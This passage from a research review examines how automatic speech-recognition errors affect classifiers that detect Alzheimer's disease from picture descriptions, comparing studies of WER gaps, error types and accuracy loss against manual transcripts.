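Gómez-Zaragozá and colleagues found a gap of only about 2 points when they ran Whisper-large on ADReSS recordings, a fifth of the gap Liu and colleagues found. The teams' different versions of Whisper can't be the main reason, because their results also differed on the same Wav2vec2 model (large-xlsr-53). Its average WER was 65% in both studies, but the gap between patients and controls was 7 points in Gómez-Zaragozá's study and 16 in Liu's.

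The reference transcripts are a more likely cause. Gómez-Zaragozá and colleagues removed incomplete and unintelligible words and replaced phonetic spellings with the normal forms. Liu and colleagues removed the coding symbols but aimed to keep everything people said, including the interviewers' prompts. Both teams note that people with Alzheimer's disease produce more incomplete words. A recogniser rarely transcribes these fragments correctly, so leaving them in the reference adds more errors to the patients' total than to the controls'.

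Either choice is defensible. Fragments are part of patients' speech, and a recogniser that drops them loses information. But a classifier that uses only the names of objects in the picture is not affected by a missing "coo-" before "cookie". The smaller gap may be the better guide for such a classifier, and the larger gap for one that uses hesitations and false starts.

### How little one person's error rate reveals

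In Gómez-Zaragozá and colleagues' results for Whisper-large, the groups' average error rates differed by 2 points, while the standard deviation across all speakers was 21 points. The groups therefore overlapped, and many controls had higher error rates than the average patient.

One way to express the overlap is to ask how often a random patient has a higher WER than a random control. This is the AUC of a classifier that uses nothing but WER. If the error rates in each group follow a bell curve, the answer is:

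P(patient's WER > control's WER) = Φ(gap / √(SD₁² + SD₂²))

SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of the two groups, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the standard normal curve. With a gap of 2.3 points and a standard deviation of 21 in both groups, the probability is 53%, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. This is an approximation because real error rates are skewed, with a few very high values.

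The estimated gap is also uncertain. With 54 people in each group and this much spread, the data are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 6 points lower to 10 points higher in patients than in the other group.

The larger gap that Liu and colleagues measured leads to a similar conclusion. If the spread in their data was also about 21 points, a random patient would have a higher WER than a random control 65% of the time. By comparison, Samanta's simple word-counting classifier ranked patients above controls 85% of the time on similar recordings.

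Newer recordings with lower error rates might separate the groups better, but we can't tell from Braun and colleagues' averages without a measure of spread. Soroski and colleagues' study provides some evidence from a reading task, in which the match error rate averaged 15% for controls (standard deviation 10 points) and 22% for memory clinic patients (standard deviation 19 points). By the same formula, a random patient would have a higher error rate than a random control 63% of the time.

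Error rates in that study varied almost twice as much among patients as among controls, so the extra errors probably fell heavily on some patients and hardly at all on others. The average gap can therefore be modest even when some patients' transcripts are close to useless. A clinic can't easily identify these patients, because calculating a WER requires the manual transcript that the software was supposed to replace. Many recognisers provide confidence scores, but these are a weak substitute for a WER. In the reading task, the average confidence score from Google's recogniser was 0.94 for controls and 0.91 for patients, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.07.

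## Which recognition errors change the classifier's answer?

Which errors matter depends on what the classifier measures. Missing words do the most damage to a classifier that relies on grammatical features, while a classifier that uses BERT is more sensitive to errors in the words for things and actions in the picture. Most of the evidence comes from two experiments, published in 2019 and 2024, in which researchers deliberately altered manual transcripts and recorded how the results changed.

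### One type of error at a time

Real recognisers delete, substitute and insert words in the same transcript, so their output can't reveal which type of error did the harm. Balagopalan, Shkaruta and Novikova (2019), in *Impact of ASR on Alzheimer's Disease Detection*, therefore made the errors themselves. They took manual transcripts of 409 picture descriptions from the Pitt corpus, 180 by people with Alzheimer's disease and 229 by healthy people, and picked 20%, 40% or 60% of the words at random. They then changed the picked words in one of three ways:

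- They deleted the word.
- They substituted a similar-sounding word from the 2,000 most common words in a collection of telephone conversations, so "stool" might become "school".
- They inserted a new word after it, choosing the one most likely to come next in those conversations.

The classifier was a small neural network that used 507 features of each recording, covering grammar, vocabulary, the content of the description and the sound of the voice. The researchers measured its performance with F1, which for patients is:

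F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of patients correctly flagged, FP the number of healthy people wrongly flagged and FN the number of patients missed. The researchers calculated F1 for healthy people in the same way and averaged the two scores, which gave 79.8% on the unaltered transcripts.

At an error rate of 40%, deletions reduced F1 by more than 10%, substitutions by 6.3% and insertions by 2.8%. The differences grew at higher error rates. Balagopalan and colleagues also added random noise directly to the feature values, and found that insertions and substitutions affected the classifier in much the same way as this noise, while deletions did significantly more harm.

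Deletions were also the most harmful errors in a second dataset, which covered 97 people over 50. The researchers classified these people as healthy or probable MCI by their scores on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment.

To check that the artificial errors were realistic, the researchers ran the recordings through a speech recogniser, Kaldi's ASpIRE model. They compared each manual transcript with the recogniser's version and with the artificially damaged version, using BLEU, a score for how many short word sequences two texts share. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.72 on the Pitt recordings and 0.66 on the second collection, so transcripts that the recogniser damaged more also tended to be damaged more in the simulation. But BLEU doesn't show whether the same words went missing, which matters a great deal.

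Deletions, the most harmful type of error, were also the most common in ASpIRE's real output for the Pitt recordings, making up 54% of errors for healthy speakers and 57% for patients. In the second collection, deletions made up less than a quarter of errors and substitutions over 60%.

Even the lowest error rate tested in this experiment is high for a current recogniser. In the 2026 tests on older people's speech, Whisper deleted 4–5% of words. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which errors are worst than of how much accuracy a clinic would lose today.

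### Why missing words distort grammar

Many of the grammar features come from a parser, a program that divides a sentence into phrases. It might divide "the boy is on the stool" into a noun phrase ("the boy") and a verb phrase ("is on the stool"). The classifier receives the frequency of each such pattern, called a production rule. If the recogniser drops "is", the sentence has no verb and the parser assigns it a different structure. If the recogniser replaces "is" with a wrong word, the sentence often still parses. Balagopalan and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that their substituted and inserted words were common ones, which helped to preserve the basic structure.

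Recognition errors can also change discourse features. Some of these features treat the transcript as a graph, with a point for each different word and a line from each word to the next. In "the stool and the", the path from "the" back to itself takes three steps. If the recognizer drops "and", the path takes two steps, which changes a feature that counts three-step loops even though the speaker's message is the same.

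The researchers found 18 features that followed the number of deletions more closely than the number of insertions or substitutions. Fifteen described grammar or discourse and three described vocabulary. In the second collection, the numbers were 31 and eight.

A feature can change a lot without affecting the result, so they also estimated how much the classifier relied on each one:

importance of feature k = average of ∂L / ∂xₖ

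L is the classifier's loss, which measures how wrong its prediction is, and xₖ is the feature's value. A large result means that a small change in the feature changes the loss a lot. The ten most important features in the grammar and discourse group averaged about 0.95, against 0.92 for vocabulary. This difference is very small, so the experiment is stronger evidence that deletions distort grammar features than that the classifier depends more on grammar than on vocabulary.

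Novikova, Balagopalan and colleagues (2019), in *Lexical Features Are More Vulnerable, Syntactic Features Have More Predictive Power*, tried to settle this second point. They deleted 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of words at random and measured how far each group of features moved, in standard deviations. At 40%, vocabulary features in the Pitt transcripts had moved by 0.75 and grammar features by 0.62. They then fitted this equation to the change in F1:

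ΔF1 = α × (shift in grammar features) + β × (shift in vocabulary features)

For all four classifiers, α was 1.8 to 2 times as large as β, which suggests that a shift in grammar does about twice as much harm as an equal shift of the other kind. But each fit used only the four deletion levels, and both shifts grow as more words are deleted, so their effects are hard to separate and the ratio could easily be wrong.

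In one of their examples, deleting a fifth of the words from a healthy speaker's description was enough to change the classifier's label to Alzheimer's disease. The deletion raised the number of clauses per sentence from 1.1 to 1.22. Another healthy speaker's description kept the correct label until 60% of the words had been deleted. The paper links the first speaker's change of label to the clause count, but when the researchers deleted more words, the count fell to 1.0 and the label stayed wrong, so other features must have contributed.

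### A 34% error rate with no loss of accuracy

Recognition errors can change individual labels even when overall accuracy stays the same. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2024) used a recogniser with a WER of 33.9% on the 48 ADReSS test recordings, and their classifier was right for 88% of people with either its transcripts or manual ones. However, the label changed for eight of the 48 people, in seven cases from "healthy" to "Alzheimer's disease".

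Kang and colleagues used BERT, rather than hand-built features, to turn each transcript into a vector of 768 numbers, which they compressed to 108. A support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates two groups of points, then classified each transcript as a patient's or a control's. The researchers trained it only on manual transcripts.

They looked for an explanation in the words that the recogniser got wrong. For the 40 people whose label did not change, stopwords (very common words such as "the", "is" and "she") made up 60% of the errors and 58% of everything these people said. The recogniser handled stopwords and other words about equally badly, with a WER of 32.4% for stopwords and 29.8% for all other words.

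Words for the contents of the picture had proportionally fewer errors. Kang and colleagues chose 39 keywords, such as "cookie", "sink", "mother" and "overflow" (the printed list has only 36, and "stool" is not among them). The WER for these words was 14.3%, and they accounted for 9% of all errors. These figures imply that keywords made up about a fifth of the words spoken, so they had less than half the errors expected from their share of the words.

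The researchers suggest that the keywords were easier to recognise because they are longer and appeared often in the recogniser's training data. The second reason limits how far the result applies, because they had adapted the recogniser on 59 hours of recordings from the Pitt corpus, in which nearly everyone talks about cookies and sinks. A general-purpose recogniser might get more of the keywords wrong, even with a lower overall WER.

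### Measuring how close a result is to changing

A label shows only which side of the boundary a transcript falls on. To detect smaller effects, Kang and colleagues calculated the signed distance from each transcript's vector to the boundary:

d = (w·x + b) / ||w||

Here x is the transcript's vector, w is a vector perpendicular to the boundary, b is a constant that sets the boundary's position, and ||w|| is the length of w. The classifier labels the transcript "healthy" if d is negative and "Alzheimer's disease" if d is positive. When d is near zero, a small change in x could reverse the label.

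As an invented example, suppose each transcript is represented by two numbers instead of 108. Let w = (3, 4) and b = −5, so ||w|| = 5. A transcript at x = (0.5, 0.5) has d = (1.5 + 2 − 5)/5 = −0.3, which is on the healthy side. If losing some words moves it to (1, 0.75), then d = (3 + 3 − 5)/5 = 0.2, and the label changes.

Kang and colleagues removed stopwords from the manual transcripts in steps of 10%, recalculating d each time, and then did the same with keywords. For comparison, they removed equal numbers of other words. In further runs, they replaced words with random ones instead of removing them.

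Removing all the stopwords, well over half the transcript, moved the average distance towards the Alzheimer's side but not across the boundary. Removing keywords moved it across, but only after about 70% of them were gone. Keywords were about a fifth of the words, so losing roughly 14% of a transcript changed the average result when the lost words were keywords.

The recogniser got only 14.3% of keywords wrong, far below 70%, which helps to explain why most labels did not change. The average over all participants crossed zero at 70%, but people who start close to the boundary would cross it with fewer keyword errors, so 70% is not a safe limit for an individual. The researchers had expected keywords to have a stronger effect. They suggest that BERT also uses information above the level of single words, such as sentence length.

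### How much of the signal is in the content?

In a simple word-counting classifier, a word's coefficient determines how much an error in recognising that word changes the score. Samanta's model gives "cookie" a coefficient of −0.091 and the pair "reaching cookie" one of −0.084, both pointing towards "healthy". If the recogniser misses "cookie" in "reaching for the cookie", the classifier counts neither term and the score moves away from "healthy".

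The effect is harder to predict with BERT. Novikova (2021), in *Robustness and Sensitivity of BERT Models Predicting Alzheimer's Disease from Text*, trained BERT on unaltered ADReSS transcripts and tested it on altered ones. Deleting every "um" and "uh" did not change its accuracy, sensitivity or specificity. Deleting every mention of the picture's subjects, places, objects and actions reduced accuracy only from 83% to 81%, which looks like further evidence of robustness.

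Accuracy changed little because two larger changes nearly cancelled out. The classifier correctly cleared fewer healthy people (16 out of 24, down from 21) but correctly flagged more patients (23 out of 24, up from 19). Removing the content makes a healthy person's description look like a patient's, which fits the direction of the shift in Kang and colleagues' experiment. However, the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and deleting only the objects lowered accuracy more than deleting all the content, so the exact figures are unreliable.

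The experiment by Li, Song and colleagues (2023) in *Leveraging Pretrained Representations with Task-related Keywords for Alzheimer's Disease Detection* may be weaker evidence for the importance of keywords than it seems. They multiplied BERT's vectors for a description by its vectors for a list of words from the picture, and a classifier using the products correctly classified 86% of the ADReSS test set. With an empty list, accuracy fell to 52%, about the same as guessing. However, the products made with the keywords still contain information about the whole description, while an empty list probably leaves the classifier with no information at all, so a list of words unrelated to the picture would have been a fairer comparison.

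A better test keeps the content and changes the wording. *Beyond surface form* used a language model to rewrite the ADReSS transcripts as summaries or as a series of scenes. BERT's F1 was 0.80 on the original transcripts and about 0.70 on both the longest summaries and the scenes. Guessing would give about 0.50, so BERT kept roughly two-thirds of its advantage over guessing after the rewriting. The rest presumably came from how people spoke, although the rewriting may also have lost some content.

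### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Which errors matter depends partly on the classifier. Balagopalan and colleagues used features that depend directly on small words such as "is" and "the", which a parser needs to work out the structure of a sentence. The BERT classifier in Kang and colleagues' experiment gave more weight to content words.

The other reason is that different words went missing. Deleting 40% of words at random removes about 40% of the keywords too, whereas Kang and colleagues' recogniser had a WER of 34% but got only 14% of keywords wrong. Random deletion therefore loses much more of a description's content than this recogniser did, and some of the damage that Balagopalan and colleagues attribute to grammar may come from lost content. Neither team tried the other's method on its own classifier, so the amount is unknown.

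Errors in stopwords can still change the classifier's answer, because stopwords include pronouns, and people with Alzheimer's disease tend to use "he" or "it" where others would name the person or thing. In the original ADReSS transcripts, *Beyond surface form* found an average of 1.10 pronouns per noun for patients and 0.60 for controls. If a recogniser dropped half of a typical patient's pronouns but kept the nouns, the ratio would fall to 0.55, below the control average, and a classifier that used the ratio would lose one of its clearest signs of the disease.

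Word endings can also matter. Kurdi (2026), in *Morphological Simplification in Alzheimer's Disease*, found that the patients in ADReSS used fewer words with suffixes, fewer forms like "is drying" and more past-tense verbs than the controls. A recogniser that outputs "dry" for "drying" keeps the keyword but removes part of this pattern. Even manual transcripts can lose such details. Kurdi had to restore contractions in 50 of the 156 transcripts because most were missing.

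It is less clear how much word forms improve a classifier. Kurdi's best model based on them had an F1 of 0.85 when Kurdi chose the features using results on the test data, but 0.62 when Kurdi used training data alone. Adding word forms to BERT raised AUC from 0.89 to 0.91 but did not improve F1. A clinic that uses BERT can therefore worry less about word endings lost in speech recognition than a clinic whose classifier counts them.

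### Real errors are not random

Both experiments picked words at random within a category, so neither tested what happens when errors cluster, as real ones tend to. Cohn and colleagues found more errors in quieter speech, so the transcript may lose a whole clause when a speaker's voice drops for a few seconds. Losing 20 words in a row could remove every mention of the overflowing sink, while losing 20 scattered words might leave each part of the picture mentioned at least once. Clustered deletions could also do less damage to grammar, because the remaining sentences stay intact.

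Random errors also affect patients and controls equally. Liu and colleagues point out that errors in real transcripts partly reflect patients' indistinct pronunciation and broken speech. Unlike random deletions, these errors can therefore help a classifier distinguish patients from controls.

The keyword results apply more narrowly, because the keyword list is for one picture. A clinic that used another picture would need a new list and would have to check how well its recogniser handled those words. Even for the Cookie Theft picture, researchers disagree about which words belong on the list. Li, Song and colleagues included "stool", which Kang and colleagues left out.

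### Weighting errors by importance

If some errors matter more than others, an error rate should weight them differently. Researchers proposed weighting errors by their relevance to the task as early as 2005. More recently, in *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) asked two clinicians to compare 298 patient utterances with a recogniser's transcripts and rate whether each error would change their understanding of the patient's condition. Word error rate (WER) matched these ratings poorly, since turning "there is" into "there isn't" counts as one wrong word but can reverse the meaning.

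Ellis and colleagues then developed instructions for a large language model to do the rating. On 50 test cases, the model matched the clinicians' agreed ratings 90% of the time. The clinicians' first ratings had matched the agreed ratings 94% and 80% of the time, so the model performed about as well as an individual clinician.

In *SITAR* (October 2026), Lu, Liu and colleagues present a general measure of recognition errors that does not need a large model once it is trained. It sorts errors into three levels: those that change only the wording, those that change how a listener takes the message, and those that change the outcome, such as a wrong departure time. The worst error largely determines the score, and the number of errors adjusts it slightly.

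Both measures score a transcript on how well it preserves the speaker's meaning, which suits a medical consultation better than a dementia test. A recogniser that tidies broken sentences, as Whisper can, might score well on both. Ellis and colleagues studied conversations about cataract surgery and general practice, where nobody was trying to diagnose the patient from the way they spoke.

An error measure for dementia screening would have to weight each word by how much it affects the classifier's result. In the first section's example, the recogniser dropped "um" and "a" from "the boy is on the um stool reaching for a cookie" and turned "stool" into "school", for a WER of 27%. The error rate is 25% for the four content words alone and 100% for fillers alone. Kang and colleagues' distance could supply more exact weights, because the change in d when a word is removed directly measures how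 much that word matters to the result. These weights would apply only to the classifier and picture used to calculate them.

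## How much accuracy is lost when software replaces the human transcriber?

When software replaces the human transcriber of picture descriptions, a classifier's AUC usually falls by 0.02 to 0.10, and its accuracy falls by up to nine percentage points. These figures come from studies published between 2022 and 2026 that ran the same classifier on manual and ASR transcripts, mostly with word error rates of 30% or more. The loss depends on the recogniser, the classifier and the speaking task, and most of the test groups were too small to measure it precisely.

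### Three recognisers and two classifiers

Heitz and colleagues made the most thorough comparison. They removed the examiner's speech from all 156 ADReSS recordings and transcribed the rest with Wav2vec2, Whisper and Chirp, a commercial recogniser that Google had recently released. They then trained and tested BERT and a random forest separately on each kind of transcript, with the same ten-part split of the participants each time. They repeated the whole procedure ten times and averaged the results:

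| Transcripts | BERT, AUC | BERT, accuracy | Forest, AUC | Forest, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0.899 | 83.7% | 0.888 | 82.1% |
| Google Chirp | 0.837 | 75.2% | 0.865 | 79.2% |
| Wav2vec2 | 0.819 | 74.7% | 0.860 | 77.3% |
| Whisper | 0.801 | 75.6% | 0.848 | 78.5% |

BERT was slightly better than the forest on manual transcripts but worse on the output of all three recognisers. Its AUC fell by 0.08 on average, compared with 0.03 for the forest. With ASR transcripts, BERT labelled about 13 fewer of the 156 people correctly, and the forest between four and eight fewer.

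Heitz and colleagues suspect that recognition errors make the text shorter and less coherent, so BERT benefits less from its earlier training on well-formed writing. Their method may also have exaggerated BERT's loss of accuracy. They tuned its training settings, such as the learning rate, on manual transcripts, so the settings may suit those transcripts best. They left the random forest on its default settings, so it had no such bias.

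Whisper had the lowest median WER of the three recognisers (35%, against 37% for Chirp and 54% for Wav2vec2), but its transcripts gave the lowest AUC with both classifiers. Heitz and colleagues attribute this to Whisper's tidying, which removes signs of impairment that Wav2vec2 keeps despite its misspellings. Whisper ranked higher on classification accuracy, where it came marginally first with BERT and second with the random forest. The results therefore support the conclusion that a low WER doesn't guarantee a good classifier, but they are weaker evidence that Whisper is the wrong choice.

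Nearly all the differences in AUC were statistically significant, including the loss from replacing manual transcripts with ASR transcripts for both classifiers. However, the tests compared ten repetitions on the same 156 people, so they show that the differences didn't come from random starting values in training, but not that another 156 people would produce the same differences. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.85 measured on 78 patients and 78 controls has a standard error of about 0.03. Some of that uncertainty cancels out because both transcripts come from the same people, but the forest's loss of 0.03 could plausibly have been near zero, or twice as large, in another group.

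### Features that change for everyone

To find out why the forest held up so well, Heitz and colleagues measured how far each of its 40 linguistic features changed between the manual and ASR transcripts of the same person:

d = (manual value − ASR value) / ((manual value + ASR value) / 2)

If the average sentence has 8 words in the manual transcript and 12 in the ASR transcript, d = −4/10 = −0.4. A feature's instability is the average of d, ignoring its sign, over all 156 people and all three recognisers. An instability of zero means the feature never changed.

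Average word length and two measures of vocabulary richness were the most stable features. The Flesch–Kincaid grade level, a readability score, was the least stable, followed by a measure of how much sentences differ from each other, the number of sentence fragments, and the share of words not found in an English dictionary. The formula produces some of the instability for rare events. For example, if the manual transcript contains no fragments and the ASR transcript contains one, d is −2, the most extreme value possible for a count.

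Unstable features were no less useful to the forest than stable ones. Heitz and colleagues explain that a feature's value often changed in the same way for everyone. Suppose patients' sentences average 8 words and controls' 10, and a recogniser that misses sentence breaks doubles both. A decision tree separates the groups with a threshold, such as 9 words. If it is trained on the ASR transcripts, it can use a threshold of 18 and separate them just as well.

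This works only if the classifier is trained on ASR transcripts. A tree trained on manual transcripts would keep its threshold at 9 and put nearly everyone on the same side of it. For the same reason, a clinic that switches to a different recogniser without retraining its classifier could lose much more accuracy than Heitz and colleagues found.

The Flesch–Kincaid score may have stayed useful for another reason. The formula is:

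grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

Wav2vec2 doesn't output punctuation, so the whole description counts as one sentence, and the formula's first term depends only on the number of words. Manual transcripts in ADReSS average 99 words for patients and 116 for controls. At 1.25 syllables per word, the formula gives descriptions of these lengths grades of about 38 and 44, whereas it would give a grade below 3 if they were split into 9-word sentences. Without punctuation, the score measures length instead of readability, and length also differs between the groups. Heitz and colleagues therefore warn against drawing conclusions about the disease from features that depend on sentence boundaries in ASR transcripts.

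Correlation is a better guide to whether a feature will remain useful after automatic transcription, because it ignores changes that affect everyone equally. *Automated analysis of spoken language differentiates multiple system atrophy from Parkinson's disease* reports correlations above 0.79 between automatic and manual values for word classes and phrase patterns, but only 0.60 for sentence length. Mistaking "an" for "and" raises the WER, but both are function words, so the count of function words stays the same. The lower correlation for sentence length means the recogniser has changed how speakers compare with one another, which retraining can't fully undo.

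### A memory clinic's own recordings

Soroski and colleagues found larger losses on recordings they had made themselves. They tested 77 healthy volunteers and 72 patients of a Canadian memory clinic, of whom 44 had mild-to-moderate Alzheimer's disease, 20 had MCI and eight had only memory complaints. Google's recogniser transcribed the speech, and people then corrected its output to produce the manual transcripts.

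For descriptions of the Cookie Theft picture, AUC fell by 0.063 to 0.072 with all four classifiers: a random forest, naive Bayes, logistic regression and BERT. The AUC of the best one, logistic regression, fell from 0.743 to 0.671, a loss of 30% of its advantage over guessing (an AUC of 0.5). In Heitz and colleagues' study, BERT lost 20% of its advantage on average and the random forest lost 8%. Many of the clinic's patients were probably harder to tell from controls than those in ADReSS, so the classifiers had a smaller advantage to begin with.

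Participants also talked about a pleasant experience, such as how they met their best friend. On this task the three classifiers that used linguistic features lost about 0.13 and scored between 0.503 and 0.549, close to guessing. BERT lost only 0.02. Heitz and colleagues found the opposite, so BERT doesn't always lose more. WER doesn't explain the size of the loss, because the recogniser made fewer errors on the experiences (24% for controls and 29% for patients) than on the picture descriptions (34% and 38%).

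Missing punctuation probably explains some of the lost accuracy. Google's recogniser added very little, and sometimes none, while the human correctors added full stops, question marks and exclamation marks. For the experience task, 68 of the 97 features described phrase patterns or sentence complexity, which a parser can't work out reliably without sentence boundaries. The picture task had 13 further features that recorded whether the speaker mentioned things such as the cookie or the jar, and these need no punctuation. A recogniser that punctuates well may therefore recover some of the loss, even if it gets as many words wrong.

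The correctors also added fillers and marked silent pauses, but Soroski and colleagues found that these additions changed AUC by less than 0.03.

On a third task, reading a paragraph aloud, the choice of transcript hardly mattered. When the researchers detected pauses from the audio for both kinds of transcript, the largest difference in AUC was 0.017. Most features for this task measured timing, such as speech rate and pause length, so the classifier depended little on accurate transcription of each word.

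### Forty-one people or forty

Gómez-Zaragozá and colleagues found a much smaller loss. Their best classifier, a neural network that used information about pauses, reached 85.4% accuracy with manual transcripts and 83.3% with Whisper-large. They tested it on the 48 people in the ADReSS test set, so it classified 41 people correctly with manual transcripts and 40 with Whisper-large. A difference of one person is too small to show whether software is worse than a human transcriber.

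Gómez-Zaragozá and colleagues compared manual and ASR transcripts in nine configurations, with three classifiers and different treatments of pauses and punctuation. Manual transcripts did better in five, ASR transcripts in three, and one was a tie. Averaged over the nine, accuracy was 74% for both. These results contradict the researchers' statement that manual transcripts gave better results in all cases.

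Two of the three results in which ASR did better than human transcription also come from a slightly different test group. Their accuracies, 0.809 and 0.830, are not possible with 48 people but match 38 and 39 correct out of 47. The sensitivities match 23 patients instead of 24, so one patient seems to be missing.

An accuracy of 41 out of 48 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 73% to 93%. Comparing transcripts of the same people is more precise than comparing separate groups, because only the people whose label changes affect the difference, but there are few of them. In Kang and colleagues' test on the same 48 people, eight labels changed, and accuracy stayed the same because four became right and four became wrong.

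Suppose eight labels change in another study. If the two kinds of transcript are equally good, each change is as likely to be for the better as for the worse. A split at least as uneven as seven to one would then happen by chance 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance. If the software got seven of those people wrong and one right, the loss would therefore not be statistically significant, even though six more people were mislabeled overall and accuracy fell by 12.5 percentage points. Only an eight-to-nothing split would be significant.

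The number of people needed for a reliable test is approximately:

n = 7.84 × (c − δ²) / δ²

Here c is the share of people whose label changes from right to wrong or the reverse, and δ is the loss in accuracy the test should detect. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting that loss at the usual significance threshold. If one label in six changes, as in Kang and colleagues' test, detecting a loss of five percentage points takes about 520 people, and detecting a loss of two takes about 3,300. No study in this field that compared manual and ASR transcripts has included close to 3,300 people.

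### Large language models as part of the classifier

*AI-based Cognitive-linguistic Features for Dementia Assessment in Picture Description* (Xu, Kadambi and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer design in which large language models rated seven aspects of each Cookie Theft description from 0 (normal) to 3 (severe impairment), including whether the speaker mentioned the most important things and used pronouns clearly. A conventional classifier then used the seven ratings to label the speaker. The manual transcripts came with the recordings, and WhisperX, a version of Whisper that timestamps each word, produced the automatic ones.

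Accuracy on the ADReSS test set was as follows:

| Model that gave the ratings | Manual | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 78% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 64% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 63% | 51% |

The figures for manual transcripts are consistent with 48 people, but the ASR figures are consistent with only 45, of whom 22 were patients. Claude would then have classified 41 of 48 people correctly from manual transcripts and 38 of 45 from ASR. If it classified the three missing people correctly from manual transcripts, its accuracy on the other 45 did not change with ASR. The two smaller models were not much better than guessing even with manual transcripts, so it means little that one improved and the other got worse with ASR. All four models date from 2024, and recognition errors may affect current models differently.

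Xu and colleagues also compared the ratings on a larger part of the Pitt corpus, with 459 descriptions by 287 people. They used Hedges' g, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation. For Claude's rating of whether speakers mentioned the most important things, g fell from 1.15 with manual transcripts to 0.83 with ASR. If the ratings follow a bell curve, this rating's AUC would fall from 0.79 to 0.72. g stayed at 1.05 for the rating of how specific the vocabulary was, and two other ratings separated the groups slightly better with ASR. The average g over all seven ratings fell only from 0.90 to 0.83, so combining several ratings probably makes the classifier less sensitive to errors that affect one of them.

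Clearer recordings did not remove the loss. Xu and colleagues trained a simpler model on the Pitt corpus to predict Claude's ratings from BERT's vectors, then applied it to newer recordings from Wisconsin, where the patients had milder impairment. The average g was 0.38 with manual transcripts and 0.34 with ASR. Most of the difference came from the rating of pronoun use, for which g fell from 0.55 to 0.16. The researchers attribute this to training the model on poor ASR transcripts of the old recordings and then applying it to better ASR transcripts of the new ones. If they are right, improving speech recognition can make the results worse when the classifier stays the same.

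### Does a better recogniser give a better classifier?

Two other studies from 2026 compared recognisers with each other but not with manual transcripts. They can show whether a clinic's choice of software matters, but not how much accuracy is lost when software replaces a human transcriber.

Samanta transcribed the 166 ADReSSo training recordings with two small versions of Whisper, Whisper-base and Whisper-small. With a support vector machine, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.735 on the Whisper-base transcripts and 0.785 on the Whisper-small transcripts. With logistic regression, it was 0.749 and 0.776. Samanta concludes that transcript quality has a significant effect and matters more than the choice between these two classifiers.

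Samanta didn't measure WER, so the claim that Whisper-small produced better transcripts rests on its larger size. Some of the improvement could also come from transcribing the examiner's prompts more accurately, because the recordings include them.

The evidence for significance is weaker than it looks as well. Samanta divided the 166 people into five parts, tested on each part in turn and repeated this with five different divisions, which gave 25 differences between the recognisers. The t-test treats these as 25 independent results. In fact, all five repetitions use the same people, and any two training sets from the same division share three-quarters of their data. A common correction allows for this by adding the ratio of test to training data, here 1/4, to the variance:

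corrected t = t × √[(1/25) / (1/25 + 1/4)] = 0.37 × t

For the support vector machine, the t-statistic falls from 3.88 to 1.44 and the p-value rises from 0.0007 to about 0.16. For logistic regression, the p-value rises from 0.02 to about 0.37. Whisper-small may well be the better choice, but these results don't show that it is.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LSEAD*, compared Wav2vec2 with Whisper in a system meant to run entirely on a clinic's own computers. The open language model Zephyr-7B turned each transcript into a vector, which they compressed and passed to one of four classifiers. They pooled the ADReSS and ADReSSo datasets, using 274 recordings for training and 119 for testing.

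The best classifier, logistic regression, reached 90.0% accuracy with Whisper (107 people correct) and 88.2% with Wav2vec2 (105). A neural network did better with Wav2vec2 (84.0%) than with Whisper (78.2%), a difference of seven people. XGBoost, a classifier built from decision trees, scored 82.4% with both. In the paper's comparison of the two recognisers, the fourth classifier, a support vector machine, scored 87.4% with Whisper and 82.4% with Wav2vec2. But the paper's main results list 82.4% for what appears to be the same test with Whisper. If that figure is right, the two recognisers tied on this classifier.

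Wang and colleagues take these results as evidence that their system doesn't depend on a particular recogniser, which is fair for the range they tested. But they didn't report WER or run the system on the manual transcripts that come with ADReSS, so the system could have lost the same amount of accuracy with both recognisers. Both benchmarks draw on the Pitt corpus, so pooling them may have put some speakers in both the training and test data, which would make the accuracy look higher with either recogniser.

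### The size of the loss

This table collects the direct comparisons of manual and ASR transcripts. It omits Xu and colleagues' two weakest models and includes only the best configuration from Gómez-Zaragozá and colleagues.

| Study | Task | People tested | Classifier | Manual | ASR | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heitz and colleagues | Picture | 156 | BERT | AUC 0.899 | 0.801–0.837 | 0.062–0.098 |
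| Heitz and colleagues | Picture | 156 | Random forest | AUC 0.888 | 0.848–0.865 | 0.023–0.040 |
| Soroski and colleagues | Picture | 149 | Four classifiers | AUC 0.686–0.743 | 0.617–0.671 | 0.063–0.072 |
| Soroski and colleagues | Pleasant experience | 149 | Three using features | AUC 0.636–0.677 | 0.503–0.549 | 0.128–0.133 |
| Soroski and colleagues | Pleasant experience | 149 | BERT | AUC 0.650 | 0.630 | 0.020 |
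| Soroski and colleagues | Reading | 149 | Three using features | AUC 0.587–0.677 | 0.589–0.677 | −0.002 to 0.017 |
| Gómez-Zaragozá and colleagues | Picture | 48 | Neural network | 85.4% | 83.3% | 2 points |
| Kang and colleagues | Picture | 48 | BERT with support vector machine | 88% | 88% | None |
| Xu and colleagues | Picture | 48 manual, 45 ASR | Claude's ratings | 85% | 84% | 1 point |
| Xu and colleagues | Picture | 48 manual, 45 ASR | GPT-4o's ratings | 81% | 78% | 3 points |

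In the two larger studies, which deserve the most weight, AUC for picture descriptions fell by 0.03 to 0.08, averaged over recognisers. Accuracy in Heitz and colleagues' study fell by three to nine points. The smaller studies found losses of zero to three points, which don't conflict with this, because a test on 48 people can easily miss a loss of five or even ten points. In some other studies, ASR transcripts gave better results than manual ones, but with groups this small, that will sometimes happen by chance alone.

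The evidence for other tasks is too limited to give a range. The pleasant-experience results come from one study, one recogniser and one set of features, but they show that a classifier can become almost useless at a WER below 30%.

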